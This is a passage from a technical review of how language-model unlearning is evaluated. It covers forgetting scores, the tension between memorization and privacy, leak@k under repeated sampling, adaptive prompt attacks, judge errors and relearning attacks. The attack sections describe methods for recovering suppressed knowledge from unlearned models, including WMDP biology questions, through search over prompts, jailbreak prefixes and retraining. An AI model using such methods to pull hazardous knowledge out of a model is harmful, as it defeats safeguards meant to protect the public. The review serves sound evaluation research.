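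The main results were as follows.

| Score | Faithfulness | Stability under quantization | Stability under relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrase | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
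| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| ZLib | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Min-K% | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength is the best single choice on this evidence. However, none of the 60 models used to measure faithfulness had gone through unlearning. A faithfulness of 0.92 means that it separates models that know the facts from models that don't when neither kind has been trained to suppress the facts. Unlearned models may well have been trained this way, and the imagined refusing model could have an extraction strength as low as a retain model's. The stability tests are meant to catch this, but they measure it only indirectly.

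### A robust score is not a robust model

In these results, "robustness" is a property of a score rather than of a model. The 0.68 for extraction strength under relearning summarises how that score behaved across many unlearned models, and does not show which of them would resist relearning.

Dorna and colleagues note that a score that always returned 0.3 would be perfectly stable under quantization but useless, which is why they also require faithfulness. The probability of a paraphrase may be a mild case of this, with the highest stability under relearning (0.98) but the lowest faithfulness (0.71).

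Conversely, a fragile model can lower a score's rating. If a model hides a fact and then relearns it quickly, the truth ratio jumps. Dorna and colleagues count this jump against the truth ratio because it failed to detect the hidden fact, whereas a tester comparing unlearning methods would count the jump against the model.

Each score's stability tests also used only the models that passed that score's own threshold. The scores were therefore tested on different sets of models, and a strict score might look stable because its set included only models that had lost the knowledge. For these reasons, the results are useful for choosing an indicator of forgetting, but they cannot show whether forgetting and resistance to relearning are correlated across models. Showing that would require several scores for each model.

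### Memorization and privacy rank the methods in opposite orders

Dorna and colleagues also ranked the eight unlearning methods on the same 20 authors. To calculate the memorization score, they subtract extraction strength, exact memorization, the probability of a paraphrase and the truth ratio each from one, then take the harmonic mean of the results, so a higher score means more forgetting. The privacy score measures how closely the results of the four membership-inference attacks match those for the retain model. Utility combines performance on other knowledge with fluency. In the table, "without privacy" is the harmonic mean of memorization and utility.

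| Model | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Retain model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
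| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

GradDiff comes first on memorization and last on privacy. Across the eight methods, the rank correlation between the two scores is −0.76.

The retain model's score explains most of this. The model never saw the 20 authors, yet its memorization score is only 0.31, because it can predict much of an answer's wording without having learned the fact. The imagined model that replied "Haifa" would score 0.32 by the same formula. A method that scores 0.97 has made the correct answers, including their ordinary words, far less likely than they would be for a model that had never encountered them. Its score does not mean that it removed three times as much knowledge as the retain model lacks.

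This is over-forgetting, and an outsider can detect it. If a model assigns unusually low probability to the forget set, an attacker can reverse the usual rule and pick out the texts with the lowest scores. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that once an attack does worse than chance, a lower success rate can mean that the deleted data are easier to identify. An attack with an AUC of 0.05 reveals as much as one with an AUC of 0.95. The privacy score penalises any departure from the retain model, including both over-forgetting and leftover knowledge.

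If this explanation is right, the two scores should agree once memorization is also measured as a distance from the retain model. They do agree, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between privacy and how close each method's memorization score is to the retain model's 0.31. SimNPO is closest and GradDiff is furthest on both. Some agreement is expected because both rankings use the retain model as their standard, but they compare different scores.

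So the correlation of −0.76 is poor evidence that memorization and privacy are separate properties. Both scores could depend on how much a model has forgotten. The memorization score would keep rising as the model forgot more, while the privacy score would peak when the model matched the retain model and then fall. Among models that had all forgotten too little, the two scores would probably correlate positively.

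The way Dorna and colleagues chose the models probably strengthened the negative correlation. They ran 27 tuning trials for each method and kept the model with the best combination of memorization and utility. They left privacy out of this choice because measuring it requires a retain model. A method that could keep forgetting without losing utility was therefore likely to end up well past 0.31. The exact figure of −0.76 is uncertain anyway, because it is based on only eight models, one per method.

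Over-forgetting is hard to avoid without a reference. *FaLW* (2026), which studies classifiers, argues that a method with access only to the forget set has no natural stopping point. It also found that when a forget set contains many examples of some classes and few of others, unlearning tends to forget too little of the common classes and too much of the rare ones. If the same happens with facts in language models, the average score over the forget set could be close to the retain model's even if hardly any individual fact's score was.

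The retain model is not a perfect standard either, because a different training recipe would have produced a somewhat different one. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) therefore compares unlearned models with a population of retrained ones. It found that low accuracy on the forget set can overstate how closely an unlearned model resembles the retrained models internally. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) studied image classifiers in *Are We Truly Forgetting?* and also found that the ranking of methods changed when they compared internal representations instead of outputs.

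Removing privacy from the overall score moves GradDiff from last place to first and SimNPO from first to sixth. The retain model would then score 0.47 (the published table repeats 0.58, its score with privacy included). That is below six of the eight methods, so the ranking without privacy does not measure how closely the methods match the retain model, as they are meant to.

### The same tests on models that read images

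In October 2026 Chen and colleagues extended this work to models that take images as well as text. They repeated the tests of faithfulness and stability for 13 scores on a 7-billion-parameter model, using profiles of people with photographs. BLEU, which counts short word sequences that a reply shares with the reference, was best overall (0.95). ROUGE-L was next (0.92), although ROUGE had been near the bottom in the text-only study. Multiple-choice accuracy had a faithfulness of only 0.60, not far above chance.

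Seven scores appear in both studies. The rank correlation between their two sets of faithfulness values is −0.32, which gives no sign that a score that works well in one setting will work well in the other. The answers in the new dataset may suit word matching better. Chen and colleagues hint at this when they warn that these scores depend on how closely the replies follow the reference wording. Extraction strength was not among the 13 scores, so its lead in the text-only study remains untested here.

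A more basic problem with their comparison of ten unlearning methods is that the combined score for forgetting barely separates a model trained on the target profiles from one that never saw them. It was 0.687 for the model before unlearning and 0.696 for the retain model, so it is of little use for judging the methods in between. Two of its components seem to explain the small gap. The model before unlearning correctly completed only 13.5 per cent of the fill-in-the-blank questions about the target profiles, against 12.5 per cent for the retain model, so on this test there was hardly any knowledge to remove. The truth-ratio component was better for the model before unlearning than for the retain model. The probability of the correct answer did fall as it should, from 0.50 to 0.25.

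Gradient ascent came second on forgetting (0.774) and first on robustness (0.881), but its utility was only 0.066, and it scored zero on six of the seven tests of general ability. Chen and colleagues suggest that it was robust partly because the model was generally unable to answer. They used the arithmetic mean of forgetting, utility and robustness, so gradient ascent still got 0.574 overall, ahead of one other method. Gradient difference tied for first, but would have come fifth with the harmonic mean that Dorna and colleagues used.

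## Leakage under repeated sampling and adaptive attack

If a tester asks a model where Moshe Ben-David was born and it answers "Haifa", the tester has seen one answer to one prompt. To measure sampling leakage, the tester samples many answers to the same prompt and looks for the most revealing one. To measure adaptive-attack recovery, an attacker also searches over prompts. Both scores are the maximum leakage found in the search.

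### Lower bounds and budgets

If a search turns up a removed answer, such as "Tel Aviv", the model can still produce it, but a search that fails may have stopped too early. A recovery rate is therefore a lower bound on what a longer search would recover, provided the tester scores the answers correctly. Because the rate can only rise as the search continues, it means little without the budget, which is the number of samples or prompts the tester allowed.

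Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates with different budgets estimate different quantities, and that comparing them is like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. One of their cases is a published comparison of two ways to get past a model's refusals. One method scored 0.89 and the other 0.31, but the first kept the best of 392 answers to each request while the second got a single answer. A request that works 1 per cent of the time has a 0.98 probability (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 tries.

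They also sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with highly random sampling, and got at least one answer judged harmful for 83 per cent of them. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods reached 88 per cent on the same model with about as many tries, though with a different judge. An adaptive attack should therefore have to do better than simply repeating the unmodified request before its success is credited to its prompts.

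### Defining and estimating leak@k

Reisizadeh and colleagues give each sampled answer a leakage score S between 0 and 1 and define

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)],

the expected highest score among k independent samples. The score can come from word overlap, from a language model acting as judge, or from an entailment model, which decides whether the sampled answer implies the reference answer and returns 1 or 0.

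The obvious way to estimate leak@k is to draw k answers and keep the highest score. That estimate is unbiased but noisy, because it depends on a single group of k. It is better to draw a larger number n and average the highest score over every possible group of k among them. Nobody has to list the groups. With the scores sorted so that s₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ s₍ₙ₎, and with s₍₀₎ = 0, the average is

Σⱼ (s₍ⱼ₎ − s₍ⱼ₋₁₎) · (1 − C(j−1, k)/C(n, k)),

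where j runs from 1 to n and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The second bracket is the share of groups that include at least one answer ranked j or higher.

Suppose four samples score 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, and k is 2. The six possible pairs have maxima of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.67. The formula gives the same value, 0.5 × 5/6 + 0.5 × 1/2 ≈ 0.67. If every score is 0 or 1 and c of the n answers leak, the formula reduces to 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k). For example, six leaks in 200 samples give a leak@10 estimate of 0.27.

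The estimator works only up to k = n. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about the same formula in mathematics and coding tests, where a problem counts as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Reisizadeh's team drew 200 answers per question and reported values up to k = 128, so estimating leakage across a million users would require extrapolation.

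### How leakage grows with the budget

To summarise the growth, Reisizadeh and colleagues fit the curve

L_k = 1 − (1 − L₁)k^(−g),

where L_k is leak@k. L₁ is the leakage from a single sample, and g sets how fast the unrevealed part, 1 − L_k, shrinks as k grows. A good unlearning method should make both numbers small, but a method can do well on one and badly on the other. The table compares two invented models. Model A has L₁ = 0.02 and g = 0.08, and model B has L₁ = 0.10 and g = 0.02.

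| Samples (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 128 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

With one sample, model A leaks a fifth as much as model B. The two leak equally at about four samples, and at 1,000 samples A leaks twice as much as B. A tester who looked only at single answers would therefore release A, even though it leaks more under heavy sampling.

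The power-law fit is surprising, because a question that leaks with probability p on each try has a (1 − p)^k chance of remaining unrevealed after k tries, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain that the slower decline comes from averaging over questions. A question with p = 0.03 has only a 2 per cent chance of remaining unrevealed after 128 tries, but one with p = 0.0001 has a 99 per cent chance, so questions with very low p dominate the average once the others have leaked. They prove that, for large k and under mild conditions, the unrevealed share falls as k^(−b) exactly when the density of questions near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1). They found no such tail of low-p prompts for a Llama 3 model that attackers had broken on every prompt within the budget, and the attack's failure rate fell faster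 than any power law.

L₁ is the average leak probability, while g mostly reflects how many questions have a leak probability close to zero. Model B's leaks come from a few questions that leak readily, while model A's come from many questions that each leak rarely.

The fitted curve assumes that every fact will eventually leak, because it climbs to 1 for any positive g. If a developer had deleted half the facts and the model never produced them by chance, the true curve would level off at one half. In practice, unrestricted sampling gives every possible answer some tiny probability, so any model, including a retain model, will produce any answer if the tester draws enough samples. With a huge sampling budget, the test therefore no longer distinguishes models that store a fact from models that don't.

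Kazdan and colleagues list further problems with fitting a straight line to such data on logarithmic scales. The points all come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and their variances are unequal. The data may not follow a power law, and even if they do, a second term that is negligible at small k can dominate at larger k. Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate the distribution of p across questions directly from the counts of successes, and allocate more samples to the hardest questions. This method predicted results from 10,000 samples per question more accurately than the line did. It assumes that every attempt at a question has the same chance of success, so it does not cover adaptive attacks, where each attempt depends on earlier ones.

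### What repeated sampling found

Reisizadeh and colleagues ran leak@k on TOFU with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, on news articles from MUSE with Llama-2-7B, and on WMDP's biology questions with Zephyr-7B. The table gives the main TOFU results, scored by the entailment model. NPO+ENT is NPO with a penalty on varied output, and LoUK and BLUR-NPO are newer methods. RULE, the team's own method, repeatedly samples the model during unlearning and adds any leaking answers to the forget set.

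| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 128 | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.844 | 0.886 | 0.359 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.786 | 0.835 | 0.293 |
| NPO+ENT | 0.246 | 0.589 | 0.712 | 0.764 | 0.229 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.692 | 0.745 | 0.223 |
| Retain model | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.565 | 0.622 | 0.155 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.480 | 0.602 | 0.141 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.496 | 0.552 | 0.135 |
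| RULE with GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.029 | 0.041 | 0.006 |

Leaks often depend on a single unlikely token. For example, the answer to one MUSE question, about the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, is £45.50. In the few samples that leaked it, the model gave the first digit after the pound sign a probability of only 0.18, compared with 0.64 for the second digit and 0.86 for the last. Unlearning seems to have made the start of the answer rare but left most of the rest intact, as we would expect from suppression.

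This also explains why the sampling settings matter. Temperature controls how evenly a model spreads probability across tokens. Top-p restricts sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds p. On TOFU, leakage hardly grew with k at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.2, but it grew clearly at a temperature of 0.2 and a top-p of 1.0. When top-p is 0.2, the most likely token often exceeds that limit alone, so no other token can be sampled. A company that serves its model with a low top-p will therefore see less leakage than someone who downloads the weights and raises top-p.

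Average scores hide most of the effect of sampling. With NPO, the model leaked on 19.0 per cent of TOFU questions when it always chose the most probable token (greedy decoding), and on an average of 20.5 per cent under sampling. These figures are similar because two changes almost cancelled out. Under sampling, questions that had been safe under greedy decoding leaked 10.7 per cent of the time, while those that had leaked did so only 62.4 per cent of the time.

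The paper reports that the ranking of methods mostly stays the same across temperature, top-p and k, and agrees with the ranking under greedy decoding. The TOFU figures support this, with a rank correlation of 0.96 between k = 1 and k = 128 for the seven unlearning methods, including the team's PMC comparison. One sample per question is enough to separate GradDiff from BLUR-NPO.

The exceptions involve pairs with similar leakage. LoUK leaks less than BLUR-NPO up to k = 64 and more at k = 128. In 25 repeat runs on one model, the standard deviation at k = 128 was below 0.007, so the gap of 0.05 is unlikely to be sampling noise. The fitted curves do not reproduce this reversal. Their values at k = 128 are 0.52 for LoUK and 0.54 for BLUR-NPO, and they would not cross until k was above 10,000. LoUK's measured leakage is below its fitted curve in the middle of the range and well above it at the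 end, so extrapolating the curve would make LoUK look safer than it is.

On MUSE, GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO all score between 0.93 and 0.95 by k = 128, so close to the ceiling that their order means little. On WMDP, NPO's accuracy stayed at 26 per cent at every budget. When the team added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option, NPO chose it 94 per cent of the time, and when they removed the options, it produced gibberish. Its leakage score of zero on WMDP is therefore not evidence of careful removal.

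### Leaks from a model that never learned the answer

One MUSE question asks which number will replace 666 on the bus route to Hel, in Poland. The answer is 669. The retain model, which was not trained on the source article, produced meaningless codes under greedy decoding, but the most revealing of its 64 samples gave the correct number.

The question itself contains most of the answer, since a replacement for 666 is likely to be a number close to it. If only a tenth of the model's answers changed the last digit of 666, with each of the nine alternatives equally likely, the chance of at least one "669" in 64 samples would still be about 51 per cent. The retain model also produced the figures of 11,000 for the job cuts Vodafone had announced and 100 gigabytes for the data hackers had stolen from a Russian weapons-maker. Anyone might guess a round number like 100, but the 11,000 is harder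 to explain by luck and may have come from related news in the retain set.

TOFU has its own regularities. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors. Its accuracy improved significantly on held-out questions about other invented authors. A retain model trained on 180 of the 200 authors could likewise learn what sort of answer is correct in TOFU, which may partly explain why it reaches 0.62 at k = 128.

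Drawing more samples makes both real leaks and lucky guesses more likely. Lucky guesses are the biggest problem in multiple-choice tests, where random guessing among four options has a 99 per cent chance of being right at least once in 16 tries.

The conclusions change when leakage is rescaled at each k so that the retain model scores 0 per cent and the model before unlearning scores 100 per cent. On this scale, NPO's leakage rises from 31 per cent with one sample to 47 per cent with 128. NPO+ENT's falls from 65 to 54 per cent, even though its raw score, like NPO's, rises throughout.

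BLUR-NPO and LoUK leak less than the retain model at every k, and RULE leaks far less (0.04 against 0.62). A model can leak less than the retain model only by avoiding correct answers that a model without the knowledge would sometimes give by chance. A developer may want this for a step in making a pathogen, but for a person's data it is over-forgetting, which membership-inference attacks can detect. The comparison also depends on the decoding method. Under greedy decoding the retain model leaks slightly less than BLUR-NPO (8.3 against 9.5 per cent), but under sampling it leaks more on average (16.8 against 11.1 per cent).

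### Two studies of adaptive attack

In February 2026 Rybak and colleagues attacked unlearned models on 400 TOFU questions and 100 WMDP biology questions, using up to 4,220 prompts per question. The attacker was a 7-billion-parameter language model with no access to the target's weights. Along with each prompt it had to improve, it received a score for how much the target's reply had leaked (on TOFU) or the target's probabilities for the four answer options (on WMDP). The table gives the percentage of questions on which each test succeeded.

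| Benchmark and method | One plain query | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU: SimNPO | 2.00 | 18.50 | 45.25 | 60.00 |
| TOFU: NPO | 4.75 | 7.25 | 18.75 | 36.25 |
| TOFU: AltPO | 1.50 | 3.75 | 13.25 | 30.00 |
| TOFU: IdkDPO | 0.00 | 0.50 | 4.75 | 22.00 |
| TOFU: IdkNLL | 0.50 | 0.75 | 3.25 | 22.00 |
| TOFU: RMU | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 16.50 |
| TOFU: GradDiff | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.75 | 8.25 |
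| WMDP: IdkNLL | 32 | 50 | 66 | 93 |
| WMDP: UNDIAL | 26 | 33 | 51 | 85 |
| WMDP: IdkDPO | 28 | 31 | 58 | 69 |
| WMDP: NPO | 25 | 32 | 44 | 60 |
| WMDP: SimNPO | 22 | 22 | 26 | 33 |
| WMDP: GradDiff | 21 | 23 | 24 | 31 |

The reversal in the invented example also occurs in real results for NPO and SimNPO on TOFU. With one query, SimNPO leaks less than half as much as NPO, but with ten samples it leaks more than twice as much.

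The adaptive attack recovered more than 1,000 repeated samples did for every method, but it also had about four times as many tries (4,220). For SimNPO on TOFU, doubling the samples from 500 to 1,000 raised recovery from 41.25 to 45.25 per cent. At the same gain per doubling, 4,220 samples would recover about 53 per cent, so roughly half of the attack's lead could come from extra tries. Extra tries explain much less of the result for IdkDPO, whose recovery rose by only a quarter of a point with the same doubling but reached 22 per cent under the adaptive attack. Adapting the prompts seems to matter most for methods that train a model to answer "I don't know", which fits the view that such training suppresses knowledge.

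Measured leakage also depends on how the attacker allocates the budget. Three schedules of the same search recovered 42.0, 47.5 and 51.0 per cent of the facts from one SimNPO model. Each figure is a lower bound on what an attacker could recover, and an evaluator who had run only the first schedule would have understated leakage by at least nine points.

In August 2026, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* compared recovery of removed knowledge with Forget Quality, a score for how closely a model's behaviour on plain questions matches a retain model's. The attacker saw only the model's outputs and used eight families of prompts on 40 TOFU questions about two authors. Failed prompts were retried, but the paper doesn't state a retry limit for its recovery rates.

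| Method | Forget Quality | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5 |

Taken at face value, this is a serious failure for SimNPO, which is almost indistinguishable from a retain model on plain questions but leaks nearly as much under attack as a model that never went through unlearning. Attack success also varied a lot with the family of prompts, from 45 per cent for AltPO on one to 95 per cent for RMU on another.

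The study contrasts these rates with the rate for plain questions in seven other languages, where only 33 of 1,116 answers (2.95 per cent) counted as leaks. This contrast is less informative than it looks because the foreign-language test scored answers by word overlap with the reference answer, while a language model judged the answers to the attacks. If the references were in English, an answer in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese could reveal the fact without sharing any words with them, and the measured leak rate was zero in all three languages.

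### When a success is not a recovery

A search yields a lower bound only if its successes are genuine. Let α be the true success rate of an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge accepts and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. Two models with the same true rate of 0.5 can come out at 0.60 and 0.46 even though the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both, because its errors differ in kind. Unlearning methods leave very different outputs behind, from refusals to fluent falsehoods to gibberish, so a judge could easily make different errors on each.

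Repeated searching makes a false acceptance more likely. If a judge accepts one wrong answer in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of 4,220 wrong answers with probability 0.985. Rybak and colleagues argue that their judge's errors mainly lower the measured rates, because its instructions are strict and a human reviewer found no false positives among its highest scores. This is only partly reassuring, because the search continues until the judge accepts an answer, and the same 7-billion-parameter model served as both attacker and judge.

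They also report a judging error on a question about Ben-David. The TOFU question asks whether he is working on a new book, and the reference answer is that no public information exists. An unlearned model made up a title, *Guardians of the Lost Scepter*, and the judge counted it as a leak.

The judge in the August study has weaker support. It counts any score above 0.2 as a leak. Its scores correlate 0.924 with ROUGE-L, but ROUGE-L rewards false answers that copy the form of the reference, so this agreement is weak evidence that the judge is accurate. When a person checked ten answers, the verdicts matched on seven. In one mismatch, the reference answer listed an author's father as a florist and his mother as a game developer. The model answered architect and journalist, and the judge gave it 0.739. Of the four answers the human reviewer considered harmless, the judge counted two as leaks.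 Ten hand-picked examples cannot establish an error rate, but if that one held generally, a model that revealed nothing would have a measured leakage rate of 50 per cent.

Another problem is that the February attacker had the right answer. It was instructed not to put the answer in its prompts, but sometimes did. For Hina Ameen, another invented author, the winning prompt named Karachi, the city where she grew up, and the model repeated it. The model had retained this fact, because it had already named Karachi in reply to the plain question. The judge missed that leak and later counted the prompt that supplied the answer as a successful attack.

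An attacker who keeps the answer out of the prompt can still use it to decide when to stop searching. Choosing one prompt out of 4,220 can convey up to log₂ 4,220, or about 12 bits, and identifying one of four options takes only 2. On WMDP, the attacker was free to reword the question, and the search succeeded as soon as the correct letter became the model's most likely choice. In one published success, the final wording asked about something different from the original. The wording may have forced some of these answers without the model recalling them. The attack could not force every answer, though, since the GradDiff and SimNPO models stayed near 30 per cent. Those models may have lost the knowledge, or they may favour the same letter whatever the question.

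The attackers that developers worry about usually do not know the answer. If a model replies "Haifa" 97 times in 100 and "Tel Aviv" three times, someone who doesn't know Ben-David's birthplace will conclude it is Haifa. Leak@k and both adaptive studies therefore measure what someone could extract if they recognised the right answer. That condition is realistic for code, which an attacker can run, but much less so for a birthplace.

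A researcher with access to the weights used a 100-token prefix to raise an unlearned model's score on WMDP biology to nearly 55 per cent. Feng and colleagues later estimated that encoding that many correct answers takes about 1,430 bits, while 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500, so the prefix could in principle have contained the answers. This seems unlikely to fully explain the score, because the search for the prefix used fewer than ten questions, which gave little opportunity to encode the answers to the other 1,200 or more.

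Their experiment is better evidence. They found a prefix using a copy of a small Llama model trained heavily on the test questions, then gave the prefix to the ordinary model, which had not undergone unlearning. Its accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. The prefix may have supplied new knowledge or helped the model use what it already had, but in either case a rise in accuracy under attack does not prove that unlearning failed. The attack also nearly restored an unlearned model's accuracy when they scored the probability of each answer letter, but barely helped when they scored generated text.

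Attacking a retain model with the same budget and judge would address most of these problems, because false acceptances, guesses and answers contained in the attack prompts would raise its score too. Neither adaptive study did this, although a retain model for TOFU takes little compute to train. The omission matters most for the August study, because a model could guess some of the facts it counts as leaked. Its leading example is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, whose surname means "the Kuwaiti", was born in Kuwait City, and another is that he is male.

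Other recoveries in the same study are much harder to explain as guesses. One correct answer out of 40 from a SimNPO or NPO model could be luck, but an NPO model reproduced word for word a whole sentence about how a father's artistic skills and a mother's sociological expertise had shaped an author's style, which guessing could not plausibly produce. The leakage scores of different methods were also almost unrelated across the same questions and prompts, with correlations between −0.02 and 0.29. This is further evidence against guessing, because answers that are easy to guess should have leaked from every model. However, a noisy judge would also lower those correlations, so they cannot settle how much of the 73 to 84 per cent is real.

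The rankings of the weakest methods also differ between studies. In February the order on TOFU, from most to least recovered, was SimNPO, NPO, AltPO and RMU. In August it was RMU, AltPO, SimNPO and NPO, a rank correlation of −0.8 with the February order. Rankings under repeated sampling conflict too. On 400 TOFU questions and similarly small models, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that GradDiff leaked more than NPO, at 0.84 against 0.75 with 128 samples. Rybak and colleagues found that GradDiff leaked less, at 0.5 per cent against 14.75 per cent with 100 samples. The graders differed, and the strength of the unlearning probably did too, since GradDiff in the February study answered one plain question with only blank lines. Teams can train the same method to different extents, so a ranking from one study may not apply to another team's models.

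## Relearning speed

A relearning test changes the model's weights, unlike repeated sampling and adaptive prompts. If unlearning only suppressed a fact, the model should relearn it faster than a model that never learned it.

### Four quantities with one name

Let A(t) be a model's accuracy on questions about the knowledge target after t training steps (weight updates). Relearning speed may mean the number of steps needed to reach a threshold accuracy, the area under the curve of A(t), the accuracy after a fixed number of steps, or the speed relative to a retain model given the same training. These measures can rank two models differently. The table gives invented accuracies, in per cent, for two unlearned models. They come from different original models, so each has its own retain model.

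| Training steps | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Retain model for A | 0 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Model B | 0 | 10 | 30 | 70 | 90 |
| Retain model for B | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |

With straight lines between the points, the four quantities are as follows.

| Quantity | Definition | Model A | Model B | Recovers faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to a threshold | Smallest t at which A(t) reaches 20 per cent | 12.5 | 37.5 | A |
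| Area under the curve | Average of A(t) over the 100 steps | 41 | 39 | A |
| Level after a fixed budget | A(100) | 50 | 90 | B |
| Relative speed | Steps the retain model needs to reach 20 per cent, divided by the steps the unlearned model needs | 1.0 | 2.7 | B |

Model A relearns the facts no faster than its retain model, which was never trained on them, so its speed shows only that it learns quickly. If the two models had shared a retain model, dividing by its steps could not have changed their order, but it would still have shown whether either had retained any knowledge of the facts.

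Dorna and colleagues used a retain model when they checked how stable their scores were under relearning. The studies of unlearning methods below mostly report the level reached after a fixed amount of relearning, or the highest level reached during it, rather than the speed of relearning.

### What the new training text contains

A tester can check whether a model still stores Moshe Ben-David's birthplace by retraining it on the forget set, on other facts from the same knowledge target, or on unrelated text.

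Training on the forget set teaches the model the answer again, so a high score afterwards is not evidence that the knowledge survived unless the model relearns faster than a retain model. Recovery alone can show that the knowledge was still there only when the training uses the other two kinds of data, such as facts about other unlearned authors or cooking recipes.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, which first appeared in May 2025, illustrates the problem with the forget set. In its experiments, the 6-billion-parameter model Yi-6B unlearned scientific abstracts and computer code over 100 successive requests and was then trained on the same material. In one case, accuracy on the forget set ended at 83.8 per cent, above the 78.9 per cent measured before any unlearning, so at least part of the gain from retraining must have been new learning.

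They also compared the three sources of data on a model whose accuracy gradient ascent had reduced to zero. Here the middle source was retain-set text from the same domain, related to the target but not part of it. The table gives percentage accuracy on the forget set.

| Retraining data, relative to the size of the forget set | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
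| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

A tester who looked only at the last row would conclude that the forget set and the retain set work almost equally well, but the first row suggests a large difference. The average heights of the three curves are about 72, 34 and 28.

This model was probably broken in general, so its recovery after training on unrelated text is not strong evidence of hidden knowledge. At a slightly gentler setting, gradient ascent had also cut accuracy on the retain set from 65.5 to 6.2 per cent. Unrelated text may therefore have restored the ability to predict text of any kind, and a retain model might also predict two-thirds of the forget set correctly. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* compares its models with the original rather than with a retain model, so its figures cannot distinguish hidden knowledge from a restored general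 ability to predict text.

Relearning and prompting gave very different results on the same broken model. Its accuracy stayed at or below 0.03 per cent with rephrased inputs, a jailbreak prefix (text meant to get past a model's safeguards), five worked examples and 4-bit quantization, but retraining raised it to 78.2 per cent.

### Recovering facts that the training text leaves out

The design with held-out facts goes back to Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They split the forget set into two parts, T and V, unlearned both, retrained on T and tested on V. They called this retraining on T, or RTT. One of their datasets asks for the years of twentieth-century events, where knowing one date says little about another. They defined

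Recovery Rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after RTT) / (accuracy on V of the original model after RTT).

For knowledge the model had acquired in its original training, accuracy on V returned nearly to its original level with every method they tried. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts the recovery rates in that study above 88 per cent.

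The recovery rate does not correct for guessing. Suppose that after retraining the original model scores 60 per cent and the unlearned model scores 53 per cent, giving a recovery rate of 53/60, or 0.88. On four-choice questions, a model with no knowledge would score 25 per cent by guessing and still get a recovery rate of 0.42. Subtracting 25 from both scores gives the unlearned model a corrected recovery rate of (53 − 25)/(60 − 25), or 0.80. This is still most of the knowledge, but the correction matters much more when the unlearned model recovers little.

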